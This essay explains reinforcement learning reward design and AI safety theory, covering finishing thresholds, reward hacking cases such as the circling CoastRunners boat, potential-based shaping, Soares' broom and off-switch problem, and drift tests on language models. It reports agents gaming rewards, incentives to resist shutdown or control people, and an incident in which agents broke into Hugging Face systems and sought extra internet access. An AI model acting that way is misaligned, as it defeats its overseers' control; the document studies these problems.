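The experiments on liking and wanting suggest that pleasure alone isn't enough to motivate behavior. Rats without dopamine still showed signs of liking sugar but did nothing to get it. Pleasure isn't always necessary either, since the rats that needed salt approached the lever before they had ever enjoyed salt. But these experiments used food and salt, so they may not apply to curiosity.

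The simulations suggest that dissatisfaction can sustain exploration, while a satisfied agent stays where it is. This seems to contradict Fredrickson, who links exploration to joy and interest. Both could be right if pleasure affects what people are willing to try and dissatisfaction affects when they leave what they already have. Pleasure may also teach people what to want, so that someone who enjoys her first few chess games later wants to keep playing even when she is doing badly.

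Another possibility is that good feelings track progress. Dubey and colleagues discuss theories in which mood is a running average of prediction errors, so it rises when things keep turning out better than expected. If mood works this way, an explorer would feel good because she is finding more than she expected, and the discoveries might be enough to keep her exploring. Gershman's 2025 proposal for choosing goals uses the same kind of prediction error but makes no claim about feeling.

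Newer brain recordings don't settle the question, because on Berridge and Robinson's account, the dopamine that mice released while exploring an empty arena could reflect wanting without any pleasure. A more direct test would be to change how much people enjoy an activity without changing what they can discover, then measure how long they continue once nobody is asking them to.

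## When continuing pays more than finishing

An agent that maximizes its return finishes a task only if finishing brings a higher return than continuing. Many agents that stall, go in circles or give up early are maximizing their return correctly, and the mistake is in their rewards.

### The finishing threshold

Suppose an agent can finish its task now for a single reward of G, or continue and receive b at every step for as long as it likes. Finishing gives a return of G, because nothing follows a terminal state. Continuing forever gives b + γb + γ²b + …, which adds up to b/(1 − γ). The agent therefore finishes only if

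G > b/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 10. A robot that earns 0.1 points per step for wandering will dock immediately if the reward for docking is 11 points, but will never dock if it is 9.

The robot also has no reason to wander for a while and dock later. If it waits one step, it earns b, but the reward for docking shrinks from G to γG, a loss of (1 − γ)G. When docking earns 9 points, the robot loses 0.09 by waiting and gains 0.1. It faces the same choice at the next step, so it waits again. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the problem worse because it raises the threshold to 100.

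A reward that fades only delays the finish, but one that never fades can prevent it. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for docking, and each step of waiting lowers its return by 0.1. If it stays in one room for a novelty bonus of 1/√n on the nth step, the bonus falls to 0.1 on the hundredth step, and the robot then docks.

### When a bad ending beats carrying on

Designers often penalize an agent at every step to make it finish sooner. This makes b negative, so any ending has the advantage of stopping the penalties.

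Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each move except the one that docks it, which earns 10 points, and γ is 0.99. The robot is at the top of a staircase, and falling down it loses 5 points and ends the episode. If the dock is ten moves away, going there has a return of about 0.5, so the robot goes. If the dock is twenty moves away, the return is about −9.1, so falling is the better choice. If the robot estimates that it will never reach the dock, its expected return from continuing to move is −100, and it would choose any fall with a penalty of less than 100 points.

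### Curious agents and the end of the game

In many video games, staying alive and scoring points go together, so an agent can learn a lot about a game from when it ends. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* points out that a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for an agent to get a high score in some games, such as Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. With negative rewards, the agent would try to end the game as fast as possible.

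The researchers wanted to study curiosity without this help, so their agents kept counting future bonuses when a game ended, as agents trained with Random Network Distillation did. Nobody had set a penalty for dying, but the agents avoided it because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on, and losing the last life restores the familiar full wall.

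The effect was clearest in a version of Pong in which curiosity controlled both paddles and neither side gained anything from winning a point. The rallies grew longer over training until they broke the emulator running the game, which started cycling through background colors and stopped responding to the agents' actions.

Curiosity doesn't always keep an agent from finishing. In the same study, an agent in a maze of nine rooms got 1 point for reaching the farthest one. The agent never found the goal without curiosity, but with it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The curiosity reward left in the familiar rooms was evidently too small to keep the agent there.

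In 2013, Tom Murphy built a program to play Nintendo games. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it avoided the ending by pausing the game indefinitely.

### Imitating an expert who finishes

This problem can arise even when nobody chooses a positive or negative reward per step. In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. One popular method, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's. The discriminator outputs D, its estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert, and the agent receives more reward when D is high.

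*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the usual reward formulas in adversarial imitation learning favor either continuing or stopping, whatever the expert did. By convention, the terminal state is worth 0. If D is the discriminator's output, the reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so the agent collects reward for as long as the episode lasts. With log D, which is never positive, the agent is penalized at every step until the episode ends.

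Their example has a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes straight through, while the agent goes to the middle, back to the start, then through the middle to the goal. For an optimal discriminator on these two routes, the reward −log(1 − D) is about 0.30 for moving to the middle, 0.48 for moving to the goal and 0 for moving back. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a discounted return of 0.77 and the detour has 1.06. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the reward for moving to the middle were below 0.01.

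The discriminator keeps learning, so these rewards would change with the agent's behavior. If the agent never moved to the goal, the discriminator could identify the expert by that move, and the reward for it would rise steeply. Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that the agent can settle on the expert's behavior only for certain discount factors, which depend on the task. They don't claim that the agent must loop forever, because the rewards can change.

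A bias towards continuing can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot, whose episode ends if it falls, with the discriminator's output fixed at 0.5 for every action, so the reward was the same positive number at each step and contained no information about the expert. The robot still scored about 1,000 points, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's recordings directly.

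The same formula failed when the task was to finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, after learning from human demonstrations in virtual reality. Even with 600 demonstrations, the agent completely failed to learn the task.

A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative, and agents often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

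Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by giving the agent a learned reward for every step it would spend in the terminal state, forever, instead of assuming that the state is worth 0. If the expert's recordings end at the goal, the discriminator learns to reward being in the terminal state. A learned reward of 0.3 per step, for example, would make reaching that state worth about 30 points when γ is 0.99. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. The drawback, according to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), is that the method turns a task of finite length into an infinite one and needs extra code around the environment to add the new states.

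### Time limits that hide the problem

A learning algorithm can also treat a time limit as a real ending. It then wrongly sets all reward after the timeout to zero, which changes where the finishing threshold appears to be.

Suppose the robot earns 0.1 per step for wandering and 8 for docking, the discount factor is 0.99, and every training episode stops after 100 steps. Pardo and colleagues point out that if an agent stays in one place and can't observe the time, the limit looks like a chance of about 1 in 100 that any given step is the last. The agent therefore estimates the value of continuing at 0.1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 5, instead of 10. Docking is worth 8, so the robot docks. If the programmer later corrects the error of treating the time limit as a real ending, the estimate rises to 10 and the robot stops docking, although its rewards haven't changed. The correction is right,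 but it reveals that the reward was badly chosen.

If the time limit is part of the task itself, Pardo and colleagues recommend giving the agent the remaining time as an input. In their two-state example, the agent starts in the first state, where it can stay and earn nothing or jump to the second and earn 1 point. Once in the second state, it cannot leave and loses 1 point at every step until time runs out. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent can learn this if it knows the remaining time; otherwise, its best option is never to jump.

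The one-legged robot, which earns points for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright, showed the same difference. With 300 steps per episode and a clock, it learned to hop forward and then dive just before time ran out. Without a clock or discounting, it learned to stand still and collect the bonus.

Time limits also interact with per-step penalties. Pardo and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which an agent learned from a store of past experiences. The agent moved through a grid with a 1-point penalty per step, and episodes stopped after 200 steps. A larger store made its performance much worse when it treated timeouts as endings, but made almost no difference when it kept counting future rewards at timeouts. They attribute this to the agent timing out in different places as its behavior changes, which makes old memories of timeouts misleading.

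### Circling bicycles and burning boats

An agent may never reach a distant goal by chance, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. But the agent may find a way to collect the smaller rewards repeatedly.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the other half. Circles of this size are also physically stable on a bicycle, which made the circling easy to learn.

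For example, an agent is five steps from a goal worth 10 points. It gets 1 point for each step closer and nothing for a step away, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. If it walks straight to the goal, its return is 4.9 for the steps plus 9.6 for the goal, or 14.5. If it steps closer and then back forever, it receives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a discounted sum of 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50.3.

The agent can do slightly better still by walking to within one step of the goal and pacing back and forth there, which gives a return of 51.7. It would take the last step only if the goal were worth more than about 49 points.

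Subtracting 1 point for each step away removes nearly all of the gain from pacing. The rewards become 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, with a discounted sum of 1/(1 + 0.99), or about 0.5. The sum stays above zero because each reward comes one step before the matching penalty.

OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* describes the best-known case, an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. According to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), the boat crashed, caught fire and went the wrong way, yet scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

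A loop can include an ending if the game or task then restarts. Several researchers have seen agents in the game Road Runner get themselves killed near the end of the first level so they could replay it.

Another example, from Brown University lecture slides (2024), is a robot footballer that earns so much reward for touching the ball that it has little reason to score. According to the slides, a designer could try to balance the sizes of the two rewards, but this is tricky in practice. The finishing threshold helps explain why, since a small reward that the agent can collect forever may outweigh a much larger one that it can collect once.

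### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add guidance without creating profitable loops. The designer first gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that adding F leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. The reason is that the extra rewards cancel along any route. Call the states on the route s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

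(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, as the drives did for the undiscounted homeostatic agent. The total depends only on where the agent starts, so it can't affect which route is best.

In the example, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so it is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. A step from five away to four away gives 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and a step back gives −0.95. These are the returns under each reward scheme:

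| Plan | Goal only | Plus 1 for each step closer | Also minus 1 for each step away | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 9.6 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Step closer and back forever | 0 | 50.3 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Stand still forever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

Potential-based shaping adds exactly 5 to every plan, so the agent collects the same positive total whether it paces or stands still.

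*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this approach with giving the agent the potential itself at every step. The first rewards a robot for getting nearer to the dock, while the second rewards it for being near. If the robot earned 1 point for every step it spent beside the dock, it could collect a discounted return of 100 by staying there forever.

The best potential is the optimal value of each state. Klassen (2016) discusses this potential in slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In the example, each step towards the goal would then give a total reward of 0 and a first step away would give about −0.19, so the agent could choose correctly by looking only at the next reward. A designer who already knew the optimal values wouldn't need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is a guess.

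### Why the potential must be zero at the end

The cancellation can fail at a terminal state. Suppose the designer gives every state, including the goal, a potential of −20. Each step then gives a reward of 0.99 × (−20) + 20 = 0.2, even though the potential favors no state over another. The finishing threshold for that reward is 20, but the goal is worth only 10, so the agent never finishes.

Most programs stop calculating rewards when the episode ends, so an agent that finishes loses the extra rewards. If the agent were instead treated as staying in the terminal state forever, it would keep receiving 0.2 at every step and lose nothing by finishing.

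Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero solves this. The step into the goal then gives 0.99 × 0 + 20 = 20 extra points, which offsets the rewards the agent loses by finishing. Shaping adds 20 to both plans, so walking to the goal earns 29.6 and never finishing earns 20. The rule also applies to bad endings, such as a fall or a flat battery, because otherwise the potential would change how those endings compare with continuing.

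### What the theorem cannot repair

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, potential-based changes to the rewards are the only ones guaranteed not to make a bad policy optimal, apart from harmless changes of scale such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Other changes can still be safe in particular environments. For example, charging 1 point for each step away from the goal isn't potential-based when γ is 0.99, but walking straight to the goal is still best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes that preserve the optimal policies in a particular task.

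The theorem also takes the original reward as given. DeepMind (2020) uses the CoastRunners boat as an example of shaping that changed the optimal policy because it wasn't potential-based. That diagnosis fits if the designer started with a reward for finishing and added the target rewards as guidance. In OpenAI's account, however, the game itself awarded points for hitting the targets, and the agent received no direct reward for progress around the course. Making the target rewards potential-based would remove the gain from circling, but the designer would still have to add a reward for finishing.

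### Bonuses that depend on the past

In the original theorem, the potential depends only on the state, so no fixed potential can reproduce a novelty bonus, which depends on the agent's history. A robot that walks from the corridor into the office may earn a bonus of 1 point the first time and 0.1 points the hundredth time, but F is the same both times because the robot moves between the same two states.

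In *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) define extrinsic reward as coming from a static function that, unlike intrinsic reward, doesn't depend on the agent's earlier experience. They add that most systems combine intrinsic and extrinsic reward in a weighted sum. A novelty bonus in such a sum is also never negative, so the robot can leave a room and come back without losing points, just as the bicycle could ride away from its goal without a penalty.

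Later work extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. The terms still cancel if the program uses each state's potential from the time the agent visited it, because the same number is then both added and subtracted. Novelty bonuses could therefore be made potential-based.

Potential-based intrinsic motivation does this by converting an existing bonus. In its simplest form, the agent receives its bonuses during the episode, and the last step subtracts their total, scaled up to offset discounting. Suppose a robot earns a bonus of 0.2 per step and reaches a 10-point goal on its fifth step. Its first four bonuses total about 0.79 after discounting, so the last step gives it 10 − 0.82, and its return is the same 9.6 as without any bonus.

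This only works if every episode ends. A robot that could wander forever would never have its bonuses deducted and would keep a return of 20. A time limit prevents this, but the final deduction can be enormous because it has to offset the discounting. If the robot wanders for 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, the deduction on the last step is about 460,000 points. A neural network would have difficulty learning from rewards that range in size from 0.2 to hundreds of thousands, so a practical version needs to keep these deductions small.

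BAMDP shaping instead treats what the agent has learned so far as part of the state, as in a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). The potential can then be any measure of that knowledge, such as the number of rooms the robot has visited. With that potential, entering a fourth room gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 4 − 3 = 0.96, and each further step in familiar rooms gives −0.04. After fifty rooms, each such step gives −0.5, so the robot doesn't gain by wandering. Docking gives −50 because the terminal potential is zero, but wandering forever at −0.5 per step also totals −50 after discounting, so the choice between them depends on the reward for docking.

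This arrangement still works if new rooms keep opening at a steady rate, because discounting shrinks the distant potential faster than new rooms increase it. But the agent has to be able to tell how much it knows. If it can't count its visits, the same move will seem to give different rewards for no reason.

Both methods also make the bonus less useful. If every plan gains the same amount from the bonus, an agent that has never found the goal has no lasting reason to prefer exploring to standing still. The extra rewards can still guide it while it learns. For an agent that keeps a table of value estimates, they have exactly the same effect as starting each estimate at the potential of its state. This helps if the potential increases towards the goal, but it encourages exploration less than a bonus that makes exploring worth more.

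### Changing the weight of the bonus

Another approach is to keep an ordinary bonus and control its weight. In the example with a bonus of 0.2 per step and a 10-point goal, multiplying the bonus by a weight w gives a threshold of 20w, so the agent finishes if w is below 0.5. A designer who doesn't know in advance how large the bonus will be can't set this weight reliably, so several methods adjust it during training.

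*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes two earlier methods. Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (2022) treats the problem as constrained optimization, where the agent maximizes one quantity while meeting a requirement on another. It automatically tunes the weight on the intrinsic reward to suppress exploration that is no longer needed. Automatic Intrinsic Reward Shaping (2023) switches between several bonuses according to how well the agent is likely to do at the task.

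These methods have to work out whether the bonus is helping or hurting, which is difficult before the agent has earned any task reward. Nguyen and Nguyen object that these methods use a single weight for the whole environment at any given time. An agent that knows one room well and another badly might benefit from a bonus only in the second.

Their own method uses the prediction error from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module as the bonus. It trains a small network to choose a weight for the bonus, between 0.1 and 2, in each state. The network raises the weight where large bonuses tend to come before high task rewards and lowers it elsewhere. A fixed factor of 0.001 then scales the weighted bonus down.

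Nguyen and Nguyen tested the method on five small grid worlds, mostly with keys and locked doors, and averaged the results over five runs. In the four worlds with doors, the method learned faster and more consistently than agents with a fixed weight. A fixed weight could do about as well when they chose it well for a particular world, but none worked well in every world. In two of the worlds, they also tracked the method's weights, which ended up close to the minimum once the agent could reach the goal reliably.

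The method gave no clear advantage in the fifth world, a large empty room with a goal square. The agent's task reward was almost always zero there, so the network had nothing to correlate with the bonus, and the weights stayed near their starting value of 1. Adaptive weighting therefore helps least when task reward is rare, which is when the agent most needs to explore.

A step meant to make learning more stable can turn a fading bonus into a non-terminating one. Before applying the weight, the program takes each prediction error in a batch of experience, subtracts the batch average, divides by the spread and sets negative results to zero. If all the errors shrink by half, the bonus stays the same. Nguyen and Nguyen report that with fixed weights the intrinsic reward stayed roughly constant throughout training. The adaptive weights shrink it to about a tenth of its starting size but can't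 bring it to zero.

The scaling factor kept this from doing harm in their tests. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, the average bonus is about 0.4 per step before weighting. Even at the maximum weight of 2, the scaled bonus is 0.0008. With γ = 0.99, that puts the finishing threshold at 0.08, so a goal worth 0.1 points would still have been worth reaching. The experiments are evidence that adaptive weights can speed up exploration, but they don't test whether such weights could help an agent whose bonus is large enough to stop it from finishing.

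## Objectives without an upper limit

An agent that earns a point for every bucket of water it delivers has no reason to stop unless a reward for finishing exceeds everything it could still earn. Asking for a fixed amount instead, such as one full cauldron, removes the gain from delivering more water, but the agent may keep working to make sure that the cauldron is full.

### Four ways to value water

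Suppose a cauldron needs ten buckets. A designer could score the result in at least four ways:

| Objective | 5 buckets | 10 buckets | 15 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per bucket | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Square root of the number of buckets | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 1 point for ten buckets or more | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Minus the squared distance from ten | −25 | 0 | −25 |

An objective that gives one point per bucket has no upper limit. Neither does one that gives the square root of the number of buckets, although it has diminishing returns, meaning that each bucket adds less than the one before. The objective that gives 1 point for ten or more buckets is bounded, so an eleventh bucket adds nothing. The last objective has a setpoint, so an eleventh bucket lowers the score.

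The best-known warning about unlimited objectives is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and uses up the Earth's resources to do so. A natural response is to ask for a limited number of paperclips.

### Why the broom keeps carrying water

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, argues that a limited request isn't enough. In his example, from the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares imagines the broom as a program that looks for the action with the highest expected score. If the score is 1 when the cauldron is full and 0 when it isn't, the expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full.

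The broom can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full. The cauldron might leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If the broom is 99.9 per cent sure, it can still raise its expected score by bringing more water, checking the level again or keeping people away from the cauldron. If each precaution halves the remaining doubt, the first adds 0.0005 to the expected score and the next adds 0.00025. All possible precautions together can never add more than 0.001, but each one is still better than stopping, so the limit on the score does not limit the broom's effort.

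The precautions do damage because the score leaves out almost everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. Soares adds that a program with a modest overall goal may contain parts with open-ended goals, such as a component designed to minimize memory use.

The argument depends on the broom having spare resources, no penalty for effort, and a score based on the actual state of the cauldron. Many reinforcement learning tasks don't meet the last condition. If the program gives 1 point when a sensor first registers a full cauldron and then ends the episode, the agent gains nothing by guarding the cauldron afterward. But a designer who wants the cauldron to be full tomorrow morning has to score it then, which gives the agent a reason to guard it overnight.

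Agents with limited tasks can also seek resources beyond them. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, hundreds of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research found that some of the tasks had no legitimate solution. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that the agents also worked to get better internet access because it might be generally useful. This resembles the broom's search for extra resources, but the agents were still trying to succeed at their tasks, so the incident isn't evidence about what happens when an agent lacks a completion signal.

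### Asking for less effort

Soares says we want the broom to "not try too hard". Researchers have suggested several ways to build this in.

One approach is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough. A satisficing broom told to fill a cauldron might accept the first plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of success, and it would then have no reason to improve on 99.9 per cent. However, satisficing doesn't limit how extreme a plan can be. Flooding the whole room also fills the cauldron with more than 99 per cent probability, so the broom may choose that plan if it considers it first.

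Quantilizers, which the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed, address extreme plans more directly. A quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary plans, such as those people would suggest, ranks them by expected score, and picks one at random from the best tenth or some other top fraction. If it uses the best tenth, any plan is at most ten times as likely as it was among the ordinary plans. If one ordinary plan in a million would flood the castle, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing such a plan, whereas a maximizer would choose it every time if it had the highest score.

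The protection depends on a source of ordinary plans in which disasters are rare. It also weakens with repeated use, since 10,000 independent choices could raise the risk of at least one flood to 10 per cent. If ordinary plans almost never succeed at a task, picking from the best tenth of them may not help much.

A designer can instead penalise the agent for effort. If each precaution loses the broom 0.001 points, the broom stops at 99.9 per cent, because the next precaution would add only 0.0005. But the penalty limits only the effort that the designer thought to count, so a broom penalised for its own trips could enchant a second broom whose trips carry no penalty.

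An impact penalty would also cover the second broom, because it applies to changes in the surroundings compared with what would have happened if the broom had done nothing. It is hard to decide which changes should count, since filling the cauldron is itself a change. The broom can still do damage if the penalty is too small, and its best plan is to do nothing if the penalty is too large.

Time limits rule out slow plans, such as digging a canal to the castle, but a broom with ten minutes still has a reason to spend all ten on precautions. A flood that starts in the last minute also continues after the broom stops. If nothing after the deadline affects the score, the agent has no reason to leave things in good order. The simulated one-legged robot that dived forward just before time ran out is a harmless example of this.

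### A broom that can say it is done

The agent could also have an explicit stop action, like the "done" action in robot navigation. Suppose stopping ends the episode and gives 1 point if the cauldron is full at that moment. The broom is 90 per cent sure that the cauldron is full, each further step of checking and topping up halves its doubt, and γ is 0.99. Stopping now is worth 0.9, while stopping after one more step is worth 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, so the broom continues. After three steps its doubt is down to 1.25 per cent, and it stops because another step would lose more through delay than it would gain in certainty.

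With a higher discount factor of γ = 0.999, the broom would take six steps. Without discounting or a penalty for effort, one more check always looks better than stopping, so a broom that chose this way at every step would never stop and would receive no reward.

A stop action therefore works best when waiting lowers the score. It also needs a reliable way to tell whether the cauldron is full, and it can't ensure that the cauldron stays full. If the score depends on tomorrow's water level, the broom has a reason to arrange for the cauldron to be guarded before it stops.

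### Stopping the agent from outside

A broom that is switched off can't top up a leaking cauldron, so if the broom understands what its off switch does, it has a reason to keep Mickey away from the switch. Soares gives a similar example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot programmed to fetch milk will take the safer of two roads, even without any fear of death, because it can't deliver the milk if it is destroyed.

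Soares considers adding a button that changes how the broom is scored. The broom scores by filling the cauldron until someone presses the button, and by being suspended afterwards. The designer would have to define "suspended" without loopholes, since the broom might suspend itself while a helper it has built keeps filling the cauldron. Even with a perfect definition, the broom would try to get someone to press the button if being suspended were easier than filling the cauldron, and would try to prevent this if filling the cauldron were easier.

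The designer could remove this incentive by adjusting the scores so that the broom's expected total is the same whether or not anyone presses the button. But Soares explains that a broom scored this way acts as if nobody will ever press it. It wouldn't tamper with the button, but it would approve a software update that deleted the button's code as useless.

He wanted a design in which people can switch the agent between the two scores, the agent has no incentive to influence their choice, and the agent has an incentive to keep the button working. In 2017 he reported that he and his colleagues had found no way to achieve all three.

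### Several goals with a "too much"

In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) gives an AI system several homeostatic goals modelled on an animal's needs for food and water. Pihlakas argues that because these goals are bounded, the system has less at stake in each one and so less incentive to take extreme actions.

A setpoint solves part of the cauldron problem. Suppose the broom assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to the cauldron holding ten buckets and 0.1 per cent to it holding nine. If the score is 1 point for ten or more, the broom adds another bucket because that raises its expected score from 0.999 to 1. It adds no more water if the penalty is the squared distance from ten, since another bucket would raise the expected penalty from 0.001 to 0.999.

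Having several goals matters because an agent with only one can neglect everything else. If an agent's score is the sum of the effort it puts into each of two goals, it gets the same score for putting ten units into one goal as for splitting them equally. If the score is the sum of the square roots of those efforts, it gets about 3.2 for putting all ten units into one goal and 4.5 for splitting them equally. Pihlakas recommends such diminishing returns for goals with no natural setpoint, such as earning money. Needs such as food and water should have setpoints, so that a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

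Pihlakas also wants safety to have priority over performance. The penalty for a safety violation could rise steeply as the violation grows, so that a large profit can't outweigh it. He also cites a proposal by Vamplew and colleagues in which an agent pursues performance only after its safety goals reach a set threshold.

An agent with homeostatic goals is still a maximizer, so none of this makes it try less hard. The broom with a setpoint won't add water past that level, but it could still spend unlimited effort on better gauges and stronger guards to remove the last 0.001 of its expected penalty.

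### Testing agents in a grid

Pihlakas turned these principles into eight main test environments, based on an earlier set of safety tests from DeepMind. An agent moves around a grid that may contain food, water, dangerous squares, predators, and gold and silver coins. In one environment, the agent loses points when it has eaten too little or too much, so an agent that only maximizes food will fail. In another, food grows back more slowly when little is left and never returns once it is gone.

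Later environments combine these demands, first requiring the agent to balance food and water while collecting gold, then adding silver. The last environment gives an agent points for letting another agent reach the resources. The test layouts differ from the training layouts, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a map.

### Language models that lose their balance

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the maps and tested whether language models could keep quantities in balance over many steps. At each step, a model received the current quantities and its latest rewards as text, then replied with the amounts to consume or harvest. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each ran every task ten times, for 100 steps per run.

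The model had four tasks. The first was to keep a single level near its target while the level drifted up and down at random. The second was to do the same for two independent levels, each with a target of 100. The third was to harvest food that grew back. The fourth was to divide up to ten units per step between two totals that could grow without limit but gave diminishing returns.

Both models handled the single level well. With two levels, they often started well and then pushed one of them far past its target. These are some of the runs that Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose to illustrate such failures:

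| Model and task | Clear drift from | Result after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, two levels | Step 31 | A is 3 above its target, B is 10,978 above |
| GPT-4o mini, two levels | Step 42 | A is 5 above its target, B is 227 above |
| GPT-4o mini, two levels | Step 67 | A is 3 above its target, B is 131 above |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, two growing totals | Step 11 | A is 1,076, B is 154 |
| GPT-4o mini, two growing totals, with a hint | Step 6 | A is 125, B is 1,105 |

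In the most extreme run, the model added 15 units to level B, then 20, 25 and 30, and by step 99 it was adding 325 at a time. In the run that drifted from step 67, level B was 48 above its target at step 62. Over the next few steps, the model mostly waited, which brought the excess down to 31, but then it started adding 5 units per step.

The hint in the last run told the model to balance the two totals. Such hints improved performance considerably but didn't prevent every failure. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that some runs succeeded to the end, but models that started to drift usually didn't recover. Recovery is slow in the two-level task because a model can't remove an excess, only stop adding to it.

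The researchers deliberately report no overall failure rates. They explain that drift began at different steps and favored different quantities, so averages would hide the pattern. Their examples therefore show that such drift happens, but not how often.

### Maximizing or copying

Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that language models may fall back on unlimited maximization when they are uncertain. They also suggest that the models increasingly copy their own recent answers. The second explanation fits the most extreme run at least as well, since 15, 20, 25, 30 is an easy sequence for a text predictor to continue.

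The other failures also support copying as the explanation. In one harvesting run, GPT-4o mini repeated the amounts 2, 3 and 4 for dozens of steps, although the food supply had grown and the model could have taken more. In one two-level run, Claude 3.5 Haiku used only the amounts 0 and 7 for many steps. Neither pattern maximizes anything. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to harvest too greedily, but it never used up all the food.

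Pihlakas and colleagues also suggest that training may have taught models to add objectives together, which would make it acceptable to neglect one of them. However, GPT-4o mini ended close to its target for level A in the three two-level runs above. The researchers also propose that long repetitive tasks may gradually shift a model's internal state. They compare this to boredom or fatigue but warn against taking the comparison literally.

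Memory limits are an unlikely cause, because the text of each run was much shorter than the models' context windows. Hiding the model's earlier answers could test the copying explanation, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that the tasks didn't strictly require this history. If the drift disappeared without it, copying would be the likely cause.

Long tasks can also fail in ways other than drift towards an extreme. In Vending-Bench, where language models run a simulated vending-machine business, every model had some runs that went wrong, for example because it forgot orders or misread delivery schedules. The balancing tests began at a hackathon in early 2025 with two small models from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

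### Choosing and measuring a setpoint

Even an agent that regulates perfectly needs the right setpoint. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* points out that measuring drive as distance from an ideal setpoint assumes that such a setpoint exists. This assumption is reasonable for body temperature, but people have no obvious ideal number of friends or amount of freedom.

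The agent also has to measure the variable. If sunlight makes a thermometer read 3 degrees too high, a heating agent with a setpoint of 21 degrees will keep the room at 18. It could also satisfy its objective by warming the thermometer and leaving the room cold. A penalty for excess doesn't help with either problem, because the reading is at the setpoint in both cases.

A setpoint can even give an agent a reason to control the people around it. Suppose the heating agent loses points each hour equal to the squared deviation from 21 degrees. People open a window in one hour out of ten, on average, which cools the room by 2 degrees for that hour. The agent therefore loses an average of 0.4 points per hour, or a discounted total of 40 points when γ is 0.99. It would gain by locking the window if doing so lost it fewer than 40 points.

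The designer could make every temperature between 19 and 23 degrees equally good, so that opening the window would not lower the score. But if there is even a small chance that a storm will push the temperature outside this range, locking the window still raises the expected score, just as another precaution did for the broom. The designer could also add a setpoint for fresh air, but that would protect people's access to the window only because someone thought of it in advance. Soares quotes Russell's warning that optimization often pushes variables to extreme values when the objective leaves them out.

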